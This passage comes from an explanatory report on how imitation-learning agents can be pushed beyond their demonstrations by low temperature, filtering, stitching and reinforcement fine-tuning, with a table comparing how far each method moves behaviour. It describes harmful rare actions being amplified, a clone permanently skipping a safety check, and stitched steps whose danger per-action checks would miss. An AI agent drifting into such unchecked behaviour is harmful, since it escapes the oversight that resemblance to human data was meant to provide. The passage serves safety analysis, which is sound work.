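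Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such a cautious imitator for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. *From Curiosity to Caution* later tested the same principle on the scoring model instead, by giving lower scores to answers that differ from typical ones. Accuracy on GSM8k then kept improving as the number of samples grew. This result supports caution as a remedy for imperfect scores, but does not show that a cautious imitator would restrain an agent that learns from rewards.

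### How far each method moves from the demonstrations

Methods for exceeding demonstrators differ in how much more common they can make a single action and how unusual they can make a whole run.

| Method | Single action | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | The most common action becomes certain, and rare ones disappear | Can be a run that nobody in the data completed |
| Selecting or requesting results found in 1% of runs | Up to 100 times as common | Up to 100 times as common, if the selection applies to whole runs |
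| Requesting results absent from the data | No limit | No limit |
| Stitching | A rare action can become certain, but cautious methods avoid actions absent from the data | Can be a route absent from the data |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | No limit without a penalty | No limit without a penalty |

Of the ways to push an imitator past its data, lowering the temperature changes single actions least. If the most common action has a probability of 40%, it becomes 2.5 times as common. A one-in-a-million harmful action would disappear, unless earlier actions led to a situation where it was more likely. But small changes add up over a run, which is how the low-temperature chess clone could play whole games that its demonstrator almost never managed. The clone also makes shared bad habits permanent, so it always skips a safety check that most operators skip.

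Stitching also builds unusual runs from familiar steps. On the small map, the new route from A to the goal is harmless, but the same process could join steps from different demonstrators that are dangerous only in combination. Checking each action separately would miss this danger.

Cloning only the good runs moves an agent further from its data, by an amount developers can calculate. In the Key-to-Door grid world, 3.1% of the random runs succeeded, so cloning only those runs could make a behaviour up to 32 times as common as in the original data. Reinforcement fine-tuning can move an agent furthest, because each round of training starts from the behaviour the last one produced. Even a one-in-a-million action can become common this way.

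The further an agent's behaviour is from human behaviour, the less assurance its resemblance to humans provides. This matters more for an agent that can send messages, spend money or write software. Distance alone does not make an agent dangerous. AlphaGo Zero, for example, used no human games, but it can only place stones on a board.

Developers can also combine methods, which multiplies the factors. If a user asks for a result that 1% of runs achieved and then keeps the best of 100 answers, a harmful answer can become up to 10,000 times as common, which would raise a rate of one in a million to 1%.
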